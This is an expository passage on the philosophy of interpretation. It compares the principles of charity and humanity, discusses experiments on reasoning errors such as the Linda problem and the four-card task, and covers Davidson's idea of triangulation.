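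Elliott thinks this theory avoids two mistakes that readers find in the 1974 paper. One is to ignore what Karl would do if he had different evidence. For example, Karl may be afraid of clowns although no circus has ever come to town. Charity, as Lewis stated it in 1974, concerns the evidence Karl has actually had, and Rationalization concerns what he actually does, so neither covers how he would react to a clown. The other is to think the best interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. According to common sense, people are only moderately rational, so an interpretation that made Karl perfectly rational would fit common sense badly. Elliott also denies that Lewis relied on representation theorems, which show how an idealised agent's choices can fix his beliefs and desires.

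Judging by his own words, Lewis almost certainly moved from interpreting individuals to interpreting kinds. The replacement theory is less complete than the original appears in the 1974 list. As Elliott grants, Lewis only sketched the principles of fit and said even less about those of humanity. Elliott's account also covers beliefs and desires, not word meanings, so it does not replace Truthfulness as the way to get from attitudes to what words mean.

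The move to kinds means that the reversed reading in the rain example could be correct for one man, though not for most of his neighbours. Suppose that in nearly everyone dry weather causes a certain brain state, which leads them to leave the grain uncovered and say "glip", but that in this man rain causes it. On Lewis's later view, he believes that it is dry when it is raining, and what he says is false. Davidson, who in his more careful statements treated a single person's speech as the thing to interpret, would probably say that the man is right about the weather and uses "glip" in his own way. An interpreter who met only this man would have no reason to suspect that he was unusual.

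## Assuming that speakers are right, or that they are like us

An interpreter can't avoid attributing some errors to a speaker, so she needs a rule for choosing them. She can attribute as few errors as possible, or attribute those she would have made in his position.

An interpreter can use either rule to rank candidate interpretations. Under the simplest form of the principle of charity, she counts how many of the sentences the speaker accepts would be true on each candidate, and chooses the one with the highest count. Wilson did this for the name "Caesar". Grandy proposed a rival, the *principle of humanity*, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under this principle, the interpreter works out which beliefs and desires each candidate gives the speaker, and how they relate to each other and to the world. She then chooses the candidate that makes these relations most like those in her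 own case, even if another candidate would make more of his beliefs true.

Grandy thought that we translate people mainly to predict what they will do, and that we make these predictions by asking what we would do if we had their beliefs and desires. Siantonas (2023) illustrates this in *Knowledge and Content* with two translations. On the first, a man wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy if he does. Most of us would guess that he will dance anyway. On the second, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal. The second translation is useless for prediction, because we have no idea what he will do next, or even whether he wants the team to win.

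### The man with a martini

In Grandy's example, a party guest called Paul remarks that "the man with a martini" is a philosopher. The man he is looking at has a martini but is not a philosopher. Another man, out in the garden, is a philosopher and is also drinking a martini. If we want Paul's remark to be true, we should take him to mean the man in the garden. But Paul has never seen or heard of that man. In Paul's place, we would have had no beliefs about the man in the garden, but we might easily have made a mistake about the man in front of us. Grandy concluded that we should prefer "an explicable falsehood" to "a mysterious truth".

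A defender of charity can reply that one remark is too little to go on. Paul presumably also believes that the man he means is in the room, which is false of the man in the garden. But a longer list of beliefs does not always help. *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* (Gibson 2010) gives a version in which Paul has misheard people talking about the man nearby, taking "Ron" for "John" and "philatelist" for "philosopher". He might also have misheard "Austin" as "Boston", and the philosopher in the garden might happen to be John from Boston.

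| What Paul accepts about "the man with a martini" | Ron, in view | John, in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| His name is John | False | True |
| He is a philosopher | False | True |
| He comes from Boston | False | True |
| He is standing by the piano | True | False |

Three of Paul's beliefs fit John and only one fits Ron, though Paul is plainly talking about Ron. We could raise Ron's count by adding Paul's beliefs that the man is indoors, within ten feet of Paul and nearer than the front door. But we could raise John's just as easily by adding that the man's name begins with J and has four letters. The result depends on how we choose to list Paul's beliefs.

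Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, shows that this problem is general. Anyone who accepts "John has exactly three dogs" is also committed to his having more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. So it makes little sense to count a speaker's true beliefs. To defend Wilson's principle, Jackman weights commitments instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them was false. The best interpretation is the one that makes the consistent set of commitments with the greatest weight true.

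This seems to give the right answer in the party example. If Paul learned that the man by the piano was not John from Boston, he would probably change his mind about the name and the city but keep believing what he can see. Weights also help with a problem that Jackman raises about rain. Suppose the man in the rain example moves to a city and says "glip" whenever water from an air conditioner drips on his head. If we only count truths, we should take "glip" to cover the drips too, since he would then be right more often. But if he looked up and saw the machine, he would presumably withdraw his remark and keep his belief that what he calls "glip" comes from clouds. So he was mistaken about the drips, and "glip" still means that it is raining.

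In principle, an interpreter can find these weights before she knows what any of the sentences mean, by watching which sentences the speaker gives up when he cannot keep them all. The weights may not always be definite. Jackman allows that someone might give up A to keep B, B to keep C, and C to keep A. The weights measure how firmly a speaker holds a belief, which can be quite different from how good his reasons are.

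### Errors that make sense

Grandy directed his example at Quine, but Gibson and Siantonas both doubt that Quine wanted to maximize true beliefs. Quine advised against translations that make people say startlingly false things. He later put this as "Save the obvious", where a sentence is obvious if nearly everyone would accept it without hesitation. Grandy objected that a truth can be more or less obvious, and more obvious to one person than to another. How obvious it is depends on what the speaker is paying attention to, what he expects, what instruments he has and what has happened to him before.

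Davidson made similar allowances. In his 1973 paper he first spoke of maximizing agreement between speaker and interpreter, but by the end he preferred to speak of optimizing it. The interpreter should accept errors she can understand and consider how likely each kind of mistake is. In later papers he added that disagreement is easier to tolerate about theoretical matters than about what is plain to see, and that people are less likely to be wrong about how things look than about how they are. He described the method as "nothing but epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning", epistemology being the study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs reasonable. Under this rule, the interpreter can attribute to Paul a false belief about Ron, because Paul had evidence for it, but not a true belief about a stranger for which he had none.

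Lepore and Ludwig have pointed out that Davidson's revised rule comes very close to Grandy's. Gibson finds one remaining difference, which is that Davidson considers only whether beliefs support one another as they should, whereas Grandy's rule also covers the ways people typically think badly. Grandy's interpreter should therefore expect a speaker to make the mistakes most people make, such as those psychologists have found in experiments on reasoning. Davidson's interpreter has to count these mistakes against an interpretation unless she can excuse them in some other way.

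The revised rule is also harder to apply than the original. Anyone can count truths on an agreed list, but Davidson never said how many small errors about distant things are as bad as one large error about something nearby. He admitted he did not know how definite such principles could become. Hans-Johann Glock argues that until someone makes them precise, charity is empty. This seems too harsh, since the rule gives a clear answer about Paul, but two interpreters who followed it could still disagree in harder cases.

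### An astronomer who thinks the earth is flat

Several Greeks before Aristotle, including Anaximenes and Democritus, held that the earth is flat, and he argued against them. Siantonas points out that their view was not unreasonable until people had good evidence against it, such as reports that travellers in distant places see different stars. An astronomer who had never heard such reports might accept a sentence that seems to mean "The earth is flat" and infer from it that people everywhere see the same stars.

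An interpreter who wanted to make him right could decide that his word for "flat" means "having no curve that a person standing on it or near it can see". The earth is flat in that sense, and so are the tables and fields he calls flat. He would then have one false belief, about the stars, instead of two. This interpretation is better if we count truths, but it is a worse account of the man because it leaves him with no good reason for his conclusion about the stars. They could easily look different from different places on an earth whose curve is too slight to see. On the ordinary reading, his premise and conclusion are both false, but the conclusion follows from the premise.

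Jackman's weights may not help here. If the astronomer would give up almost anything else before "The earth is flat", the weights strongly favour making that sentence true. The principle of humanity gives the ordinary reading, since with his evidence we would probably have thought the earth was flat and drawn the same conclusion about the stars.

Davidson's revised rule should give this answer too, because nobody in the astronomer's position could see the shape of the earth. Yet Davidson doubted that any of the ancients believed that the earth is flat. They did not know that it is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and he thought that someone who lacks so many true beliefs about a thing may not be thinking about it. Gibson replies that their ignorance might make us unsure what they believed, but does not show that they believed nothing definite. Siantonas adds that Davidson's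 doubt would be uncharitable to Aristotle, who would then have been arguing against a view that nobody held.

Under Lewis's principle of Charity, the interpreter assumes that a speaker learns from his evidence roughly as we do. This also gives the ordinary reading, since someone who learned as we do would conclude from the astronomer's evidence that the earth is flat. As Elliott points out, what such a learner comes to believe depends partly on his initial expectations. Someone who began by expecting the future to be unlike the past could see everything we have seen and end up with very different beliefs. To apply Lewis's principle, the interpreter would also need to know what the astronomer had seen and heard over his life.

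### Maximizing knowledge

Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007 that the correct interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. Williamson holds that a person knows something only if he could not easily have been wrong about it, so a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. Siantonas gives the example of a man who mistakes a screen showing random weather for a window. The screen happens to show rain while it is raining outside, so the man's belief that it is raining is true, but he doesn't know that it is.

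This settles the party case. If Paul means John, he has three true beliefs, but they are all true by luck, so he knows none of them. If he means Ron, only one of his beliefs on the list is true, but he knows it because he can see that the man is standing by the piano. We should therefore take him to mean Ron, since he then knows more, and we don't need to ask what we would have believed in his place.

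The astronomer is a harder case. If "flat" means "having no visible curve", then "the earth is flat" expresses something he knows, because he can see no curve. If the word has its ordinary meaning, the sentence is false, so he doesn't know it. In its simple form, Williamson's rule therefore seems to favour the wrong reading, which gives the astronomer one more item of knowledge. The rule counts only knowledge, so a reasonable mistake adds nothing. Williamson could reply that the odd reading would leave the astronomer with less knowledge elsewhere, but nothing in the story guarantees that.

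M. G. F. Martin and Aidan McGlynn have described other cases in which the rule seems to give no definite answer where we would expect one. Williamson refined his proposal in response to Martin. Siantonas thinks the refined version needs further development, and suggests interpreting people as having the best dispositions to know, whether or not they succeed on a given occasion. For example, someone who reads the timetable boards at a station will usually learn more about the trains than someone who listens to the staff chatting, even if the boards are sometimes wrong. On this view, the astronomer's reasoning counts in his favour if that kind of reasoning usually leads to knowledge. This seems to rescue the ordinary reading, but it also brings back much of the vagueness of Davidson's rule, since someone has to say which habits are good and how to compare them.

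### When the speaker is not like us

The obvious worry about the principle of humanity is that it makes the interpreter the standard for everyone else. Suppose a man wakes from a dream about his brother and says something that seems to mean "My brother is at the river." We would not believe this because of a dream, so an interpreter who assumes the man is like us might take him to mean only that he dreamed it. But perhaps his people think that dreams show what is happening far away, and he believes his brother is there.

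She can discover her mistake by looking at more than the one sentence. If the man packs food for two and sets off for the river, her first reading leaves his walk unexplained. If he believes that his brother is there, he formed this belief in a way she would not have, but everything he does next makes sense. Grandy's rule covers all the relations among beliefs, desires and the world, so she can accept one strange connection to keep the others ordinary. This works only if the speaker resembles her in most other ways. If he also wanted different things and chose his actions differently, she might have nothing familiar to start from. Grandy would say that no translation of such a person could help us predict him, but that does not show that he has no thoughts.

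Charity has the same difficulty in a cruder form. The interpreter can't compare the speaker's beliefs with the truth, only with what she takes to be true. If she thought the earth was flat and met a speaker who knew it was round, counting his true beliefs would lead her to reinterpret his words until he seemed to agree with her. Humanity would at least lead her to ask whether he had seen something she had not.

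Glock raises a different objection, which is that to ask what we would believe in a speaker's position, we need to know what his position is, and this seems to include his other beliefs and desires. Gibson answers that the interpreter does not have to work these out first, because she can take a complete candidate interpretation and ask how well the beliefs and desires in it fit together and fit the speaker's surroundings. But she also has to know how her own beliefs and desires relate to one another, and Gibson thinks that this is a serious problem for Davidson, whose account of belief cannot assume that she has already attributed beliefs to herself. A psychological theory of how people generally think would not help, because psychologists would have had to attribute beliefs to people to test it.

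In Lewis's later theory, assumptions about what it makes sense to believe and want mainly break ties, a role that Elliott compares to choosing a zero point for a temperature scale. Lewis called these assumptions defeasible, meaning that other evidence can override them, which should protect unusual people to some extent. But he also expected the usual causes and effects of mental states to leave their contents very open, so a great deal depends on the tie-breaking assumptions. If someone goes to great trouble to get a saucer of mud, we can nearly always suppose that he wants it for some further purpose, and Lewis's assumptions would favour that explanation even if he simply craves mud.

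### Which rule to use

When people talk about things in plain view, charity and humanity nearly always lead to the same interpretation, because in the speaker's place we would usually be right. Charity is then easier to use, since the interpreter doesn't have to know anything about the speaker's past. Assuming that the author is right is also a sensible way to start interpreting a text when nobody can find out what evidence the author had.

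The principle of humanity is better for predicting what someone will do, and for interpreting him on any subject where his evidence differs from ours. An interpreter who wants to learn about the world from a speaker has a reason to ask Williamson's question, because she needs to know which of his beliefs are true by more than luck. To answer it, she has to be able to tell what he was in a position to know, which is easy at a party and much harder with an ancient text.

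Jackman suggests that the rules may sometimes do different jobs rather than compete. If a hiker meets a bear, we can imagine ourselves in his place and conclude that he is frightened and wants to get away. This does not tell us what his word "bear" applies to. To work that out, Jackman would look for the meaning that makes the hiker's most firmly held commitments true. But a radical interpreter cannot fully separate the two jobs, because the hiker's shout is part of her evidence for both.

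## Interpreting speakers who reason badly

Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter expects speakers to make the mistakes that people usually make. Mistakes in reasoning are especially hard to handle because she uses speakers' reasoning to identify their logical words, such as their word for "or". She can't identify these words if she allows for too much bad reasoning, but if she allows for none, she will wrongly assign new meanings to the words of people who have made a mistake. Psychologists face the same choice when someone gives an odd answer, since he may have reasoned badly or understood the question differently.

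### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to choose the more probable of two statements:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

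Eighty-five percent chose the second. If "probable" and "and" have their mathematical senses, this is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call it the conjunction fallacy. They think people answer by judging how closely each description resembles Linda. Another 88 students ranked eight descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of the group each one described, and their average ranking almost matched the rankings by probability, with a correlation of 0.98.

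An interpreter could make the students right by supposing that they took the first statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives them less reason to contrast the two, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. The figure fell to 57% when the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist, and it was 56% when students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize.

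The reading explains some of the answers, but probably not most. Dulany and Hilton asked people how they had understood the short statement. Of 61 people, 32 had ranked the longer statement higher, and half of those 32 said they had taken the short one to imply something about whether Linda was an active feminist. The other half, about a quarter of the 61, understood it as the experimenters intended and still got the ranking wrong.

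### What "probable" and "and" mean to people

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, suspected that people were not reading "probable" in its mathematical sense. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual choice. The students then explained the German word for "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Twelve of the 15 students who had made the usual choice gave no mathematical paraphrase.

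Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the students were being sensible listeners. The description of Linda would be pointless if the question were only about which group is larger, so the students assumed the question was about which group fits the description. To test this, the researchers asked other students to judge how typical Linda was of each group before asking about probability, so that the description already had a purpose. The share making the usual choice fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

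Asking "how many" instead of "what percentage" has a larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. They thought that picturing individual men helps people see that the second group is part of the first.

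Hertwig and Gigerenzer credit the wording instead. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, feminists, or both, and only 3 of 23 students gave inconsistent numbers. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, belonged to each group, 16 of 24 students were inconsistent. They estimate that a little under half of the difference between the "how many" version and the original problem comes from asking for numbers rather than rankings, and they attribute the rest to the word "probability."

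The health survey doesn't fit this explanation well. Hertwig and Gigerenzer count "percentage" as a mathematical term, but most of the students asked to estimate percentages gave inconsistent answers.

Hertwig also suspected that the word "and" contributed to the effect. "Ladies and gentlemen" covers everyone who is either one, and some people might understand "bank tellers and feminists" in the same way. He and Kahneman tested this with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they report that "how many" questions alone did not remove the effect. But in the one experiment without extra filler questions, it disappeared when the phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists". The average estimate was 22 women in 100 for that phrase and 21 for bank tellers.

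In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 1,032 people, again without filler questions. They also used a second character, James, who was a rebellious son of artists and had left college and gone to Asia to learn crafts. Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda, and how many of 100 like James, belonged to one kind of group.

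| Kind of group | Average for Linda | Average for James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

If everyone had taken "bank tellers and feminists" to include people who are either, the average estimate should have been at least 58. If about one person in five had read it that way, that would have raised the average from 10 to 19. But the wording "and are" should then have lowered the average again, and it did not. For Linda, then, resemblance seems to affect people's estimates even when neither "probable" nor an ambiguous "and" explains the result. There was no such effect for James, so the effect depends a good deal on the description.

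An interpreter should be careful with these averages, because nobody in the replication estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, so nobody contradicted herself. When the same students saw both questions in the "how many" form, nearly all gave consistent answers. The original 85% seems to include many people who understood the question differently and some who misjudged it.

### Four cards

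Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a puzzle that is harder to explain by a difference in meaning. Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half covered. The left halves of the first two cards were visible, and only the first had a circle there. The right halves of the other two were visible, and only the third had a circle there. People had to name the cards they needed to uncover to find out whether this rule was true of all four: if a card has a circle on the left, it also has one on the right.

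The correct answer is the first and fourth cards, because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right breaks the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got this right. The most common wrong answers were the first and third cards, or the first alone.

Taking the students to have read "if" as "if and only if" would not make their choices correct, because any of the four cards could then break the rule and they would have needed to uncover them all. The experimenters also had some people who had chosen only the first card uncover both the first and the fourth, and there was a circle under each cover. Many agreed that the fourth card made the rule false, yet still insisted that they had only needed to see the first. They evidently understood the rule, since they could tell when a card broke it, but they were mistaken about how to check it.

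People do much better with familiar material. When asked which envelopes to turn over to test the rule "If it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 out of 24 people answered correctly.

### Whether experiments can show irrationality

L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment could show that normal people are irrational. As Stich summarizes the argument, we find out what good reasoning is by collecting people's intuitions about which inferences are good and looking for the simplest rules that fit most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would use the same intuitions in the same way and arrive at the same rules, so the ability must be sound. Cohen accepted that people often make mistakes, but he compared these to slips of the tongue, which do not show that a speaker doesn't know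 her own language.

Stich replies that French and Korean speakers have different grammatical abilities, so people may have different reasoning abilities too. Cohen's method would then produce several sets of rules, and we would have to say which was right. If each person's own rules were right for her, or the majority's were right for everyone, a stupid inference could count as good just because it was someone's habit or was popular. Stich thinks we defer instead to experts in the kind of reasoning involved.

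Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, add that methods of reasoning from evidence have clearly improved in the last 400 years, while English grammar has not. People also get better at statistical reasoning with training. These objections seem right, but even if Cohen's argument succeeded, it would not help an interpreter much, because she would still have to decide when a speaker had slipped.

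Daniel Dennett made the stronger claim that treating someone as having beliefs at all means treating him as fully rational. Stich answers that the students who chose the wrong cards plainly believed that they needed to see certain cards, and defended this belief vigorously. He suggests that when we describe someone's beliefs, we assume only that he is like us in relevant ways. On this view, we can attribute errors to him that we can imagine making ourselves, and an error gives us reason to think we have misread him only if we cannot imagine making it, as with accepting a blatant contradiction. Stich's suggestion is close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

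Dennett also suggested that natural selection would make any evolved creature a good reasoner. Stich's counterexample is the rat, which after a single illness will avoid any distinctive food it ate beforehand, even twelve hours earlier. Most illnesses in wild rats probably have nothing to do with food, so if the aversion is a kind of belief, it is usually false. The habit could still spread, because poison can kill a rat, while avoiding a safe food does it little harm.

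Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five versions of the principle of charity, which differ in strength. The weakest only forbids assuming in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest forbids ever interpreting them as irrational. They recommend the middle version, which lets an interpreter call people irrational if she has "an empirically justified account of what they are doing" instead of reasoning well. One such account is that people answer the Linda problem by judging resemblance instead of probability.

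They also apply this to translation. If an interpreter's translations of "and" and "not" have worked on hundreds of occasions, and she then finds people accepting a contradiction on one subject, she has more reason to think that they contradict themselves there than to change her translations. One of their examples is the Nuer, who are reported to say that swamp light is spirit but to deny that spirit is swamp light. This is a contradiction only if "is" means "is the same thing as". John Kekes argued that it does, but this is open to doubt. Hegel is a clearer case. He wrote, in ordinary German words, that a moving thing is at one and the same moment "here and not here" because he wanted to challenge the principle that contradictions are never true, so an interpreter who made him consistent would miss his point.

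If a speaker accepted contradictions about everything, the interpreter could not identify them as contradictions, because she would never have had a reason to translate any of his words as "not". She can attribute quite serious irrationality to a speaker as long as it is confined to some subjects or kinds of problem.

Lewis's view leaves room for this, since it requires only that people be moderately rational. Elliott quotes his explanation that ideal reasoning would need enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts. An interpretation on which Karl misjudges Linda could therefore be correct, but not one on which he hardly ever makes sense. Lewis did not describe these shortcuts in detail, and experiments like these help to identify them.

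### Random and systematic error

The students' errors with Linda and with the cards were systematic: most students went wrong in the same way. Systematic errors are much harder for an interpreter to deal with than random ones. Suppose "glip" means that it is raining, and the interpreter wants to know whether it also covers fog. She starts with even odds between "it is raining" and "it is raining or foggy". She assumes that, on either reading, the man is right 90% of the time and his mistakes are random.

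If his mistakes are random, he will say "glip" on about one foggy day in ten. Each foggy day without a "glip" multiplies the odds in favour of "raining" by 9, and each foggy day with one divides them by 9. After ten foggy days with one "glip", the odds favour the correct reading by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

Suppose the speaker always mistakes fog for rain. He says "glip" on all ten foggy days, and the odds favour the wrong, wider meaning by 9¹⁰ to 1, about 3.5 billion to 1. More evidence makes the interpreter surer of the wrong answer. If she had considered that he might always make this mistake, she would have found that this explanation predicts the same record as the wider meaning. She could then choose between them only by judging how likely people are to make that mistake.

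Tversky and Kahneman also doubted that people have an underlying set of coherent beliefs that errors merely distort. If they are right, there may be no consistent opinion behind someone's answers about Linda for an interpreter to find.

### Telling an error from a different meaning

The interpreter can learn more by testing the word in clear cases. She can lead the man out into the fog, where he can feel that no rain is falling. If he takes back "glip", he was probably mistaken. If he keeps saying it, the word probably applies to fog.

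Tversky and Kahneman used a test like this after asking 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg. Most of them (72%) thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Another 56 people marked which statements fitted each of several possible set-by-set results. Nearly all of them read the statements in the ordinary way, so they counted Borg as losing the first set even when he also lost the match. A misreading of "but" or of the shorter statement is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, although "likely" could still have been ambiguous.

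The other tests require the interpreter to know much of the language already. One is to explain the error and see whether the speaker corrects himself. Tversky and Kahneman call a judgment a fallacy if most people who make it will agree, after an explanation, that their error was real and more than verbal, and that they should have known better. Someone who had only misunderstood the question would tend to say he knew the answer all along.

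When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% mistakenly ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical one alone. Almost all of them (60 of 62) said they had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one. When the experimenters showed another 24 doctors that they had made the same error, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. Reactions to correction are harder to interpret in other cases. One student said of the Linda problem, "I thought you only asked for my opinion", which suggests a different understanding of the question. The people who refused to change their minds about the cards show that someone can understand a question and still reject the correction.

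The interpreter can also change the wording. If an error comes from one ambiguous word, it should disappear when she stops using that word. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a problem that contained neither "probable" nor "and". They offered the students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% still chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence cannot come up without the shorter one.

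Macdonald suggested that the students thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, in any order. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, because its chance would be 0.082 in six rolls, compared with 0.041 in five rolls for the shorter one. A determined defender can nearly always find a reading like this. Tversky and Kahneman would accept one only if the speakers endorsed it. When they showed 88 other students an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the one for the shorter sequence, which makes sense only if the order matters.

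Time pressure should also help distinguish bad reasoning from a difference in meaning, because hurrying people can make them reason worse but should not change what their words mean. There is little evidence on this from the Linda problem. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiment, 82% of the students who thought aloud, which takes longer, made the usual choice, compared with 88% of those who did not. The groups had only 22 and 24 students, so we can conclude little from this difference. Training has a clearer effect. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements about Linda, only 36% rated the longer one higher, compared with 82% of the undergraduates. But a statistics course may also teach people to hear "probable" in its mathematical sense, so this improvement could come from better reasoning or a change in what the word means to them.

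## Using shared surroundings to fix what words are about

An interpreter who leads a man into the fog to test "glip" assumes that the word is about the weather. But rain is only one link in a chain of causes that ends with the man saying "glip". Clouds come before it, and light, sound and the activity of his nerves come after it. Many of these causes accompany "glip" about as regularly as rain does. Davidson proposed that in simple cases a word is about the cause to which speaker and interpreter both respond, and he called this way of fixing its subject *triangulation*.

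### From the senses to the object

Quine defined stimulus meaning by what reaches the speaker's eyes. Davidson preferred to start from the object at a distance, although he saw a strong case for starting from the senses. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a 2001 collection of his essays, Davidson considers a dog that salivates when a bell rings. The dog would also salivate if something else shook the air near its ears in the same way or stimulated the same nerves. Similarly, a child who has learned to say "table" will say it whenever the right pattern of light reaches his eyes. A table produces that pattern only in good conditions, so the pattern is a more reliable cause of the child's response than the table is.

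Choosing the interpretation that makes the most beliefs true would also favour taking words to be about sensations. The man who said "glip" under a dripping air conditioner was wrong if the word means that it is raining, but right if it means that he is feeling what he usually feels in the rain. On the second interpretation, he will hardly ever be wrong.

Davidson's answer brings in a second person. The child makes a sound when a table is in front of him. An adult sees the table too and naturally groups it with other tables. She also notices that the sounds the child makes near tables are alike. One line runs from the child towards what he is responding to, and another from the adult towards what she is responding to. The lines meet at the table, so the child's word is about tables. They don't meet at the activity in the child's nerves, because the adult can't observe it. Even if she could,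 she might be unable to say what the patterns of activity had in common, except that tables produce them.

The two people need not receive the same signals. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, describes a family that follows a football team. Joe watches every shot, while his daughter Jen sees only running totals on her phone. Both are following the same match, so each can correct the other about it. Sumpter also imagines Joe's wife finding a notebook of consistent calculations about shots and goals that never mentions football. She could check the arithmetic and still not know what Joe believed about the game, because the same figures might describe a batch of faulty light bulbs.

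### Which feature of the object

The point where the two lines meet still leaves much about what a word refers to unsettled. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, quotes Davidson's remark that the causes of a lone creature's responses are "doubly indeterminate: with respect to width and with respect to distance". Distance is how far along the causal chain the relevant cause lies, and width is which part or aspect of that cause matters. For example, someone who says "table" in front of a table is also in front of a piece of furniture, a brown surface and some wood.

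Davidson thought that even animals without language could settle how distant a cause they are responding to. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle watch the gazelle and each other, and each adjusts to what the other does, so we can say that they are responding to the gazelle and not to events in their own eyes. Verheggen doubts that this takes two animals. That seems right, since a lone lioness who turns whenever the gazelle turns is surely responding to the gazelle too. But neither case shows whether a lioness classes the animal she is hunting as a gazelle, as food or as something that runs.

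According to Verheggen, only speakers, working together, can settle which aspect of a thing a word is about. An interpreter who wonders whether a man's word applies to tables or to brown things can try it on a brown door and a white table. If he rejects it for the door and accepts it for the table, the word isn't about colour. If he hesitates over a workbench, the two of them can discuss what he would count. They have to agree on what he means by the word, even if they go on using it differently.

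### The idea of being wrong

Davidson also used triangulation to argue that only creatures that communicate with each other can have the idea of error. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, separates this claim from the claim that triangulation determines which cause a word is about. An interpreter could accept either claim without the other.

Davidson compared a creature that has never communicated to a man bolted to the ground. The man can tell in which direction an object lies, but without a second viewpoint he can't work out how far away it is. Similarly, Davidson thought, a creature with only its own view of the world could not form the idea that the world might differ from that view. He thought two people who talk can form this idea because each learns to expect a certain reaction from the other when a table is present, and sometimes the reaction does not come. Davidson also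 held that having beliefs requires the idea that a belief may be false, so he concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs.

Ludwig replies that one person can have two viewpoints at different times. Someone sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks towards it, and finds a small withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so even without anyone else involved, the walker has a reason to think that the earlier belief was false.

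Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, answers that a person who had always been alone would have the only say in any such dispute with himself. Whatever seemed right to him would then be right, and his words would have no conditions of correct use. She thinks two speakers are better off because they settle together what a word applies to, and whether it applies then depends on the world. Yet the lone walker seems able to do this too, since he might decide what to count as a tree without having any say over what he will find on the hillside.

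The claim about animals is also open to doubt. Suppose a dog chases a cat and barks at the wrong tree. Eelink, defending Davidson, points out that nothing in the dog's behaviour shows whether it thinks of the tree as the oldest one in sight or as the one the cat climbed last time. Davidson took this to mean that we describe the dog as mistaken only by analogy with ourselves. Ludwig thinks it shows only that our concepts are finer than the dog's, so several descriptions of its belief might serve equally well.

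### Swampman

If past dealings with tables give "table" its meaning, a speaker with no past should mean nothing by his words. Davidson accepted this in a 1987 essay. He imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by pure coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman recognises no one, because he has never met anyone, and means nothing by "house", because he did not learn the word around houses. In a footnote he added that an artificial or accidental creature could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history.

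The Swampman story is meant to show that meaning depends on more than the present state of a speaker's body, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Davidson's account. An interpreter who met Swampman on his first evening would find that he says "rain" in the rain and corrects himself in the fog, so he would pass every test she could give him. Davidson could reply that a fully informed interpreter would also know about the lightning. But then she would need to know the speaker's history as well as everything he is disposed to say and do, and Davidson did not say how much history is enough. Ludwig argues that we judge which concepts someone has by what he can do with them, not by how he acquired them.

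Not much should rest on the case either way, since every speaker an interpreter will actually meet has a past. Davidson himself wrote, in a later essay in the same collection, that he distrusted thought experiments about what we would say in conditions that never arise.

### Too many common causes

A more serious problem is that when two people respond to the same thing, their responses have many causes in common. Ludwig imagines two people watching the news on television who make the same exclamation. The light from the screen, the signal, the activity in the studio, and the events abroad being reported are all causes of both exclamations. Observing the two people every night does not help, because the whole chain of causes recurs. A cow in a field also has causes, such as the cows it descends from, and these are causes of what both observers say about it.

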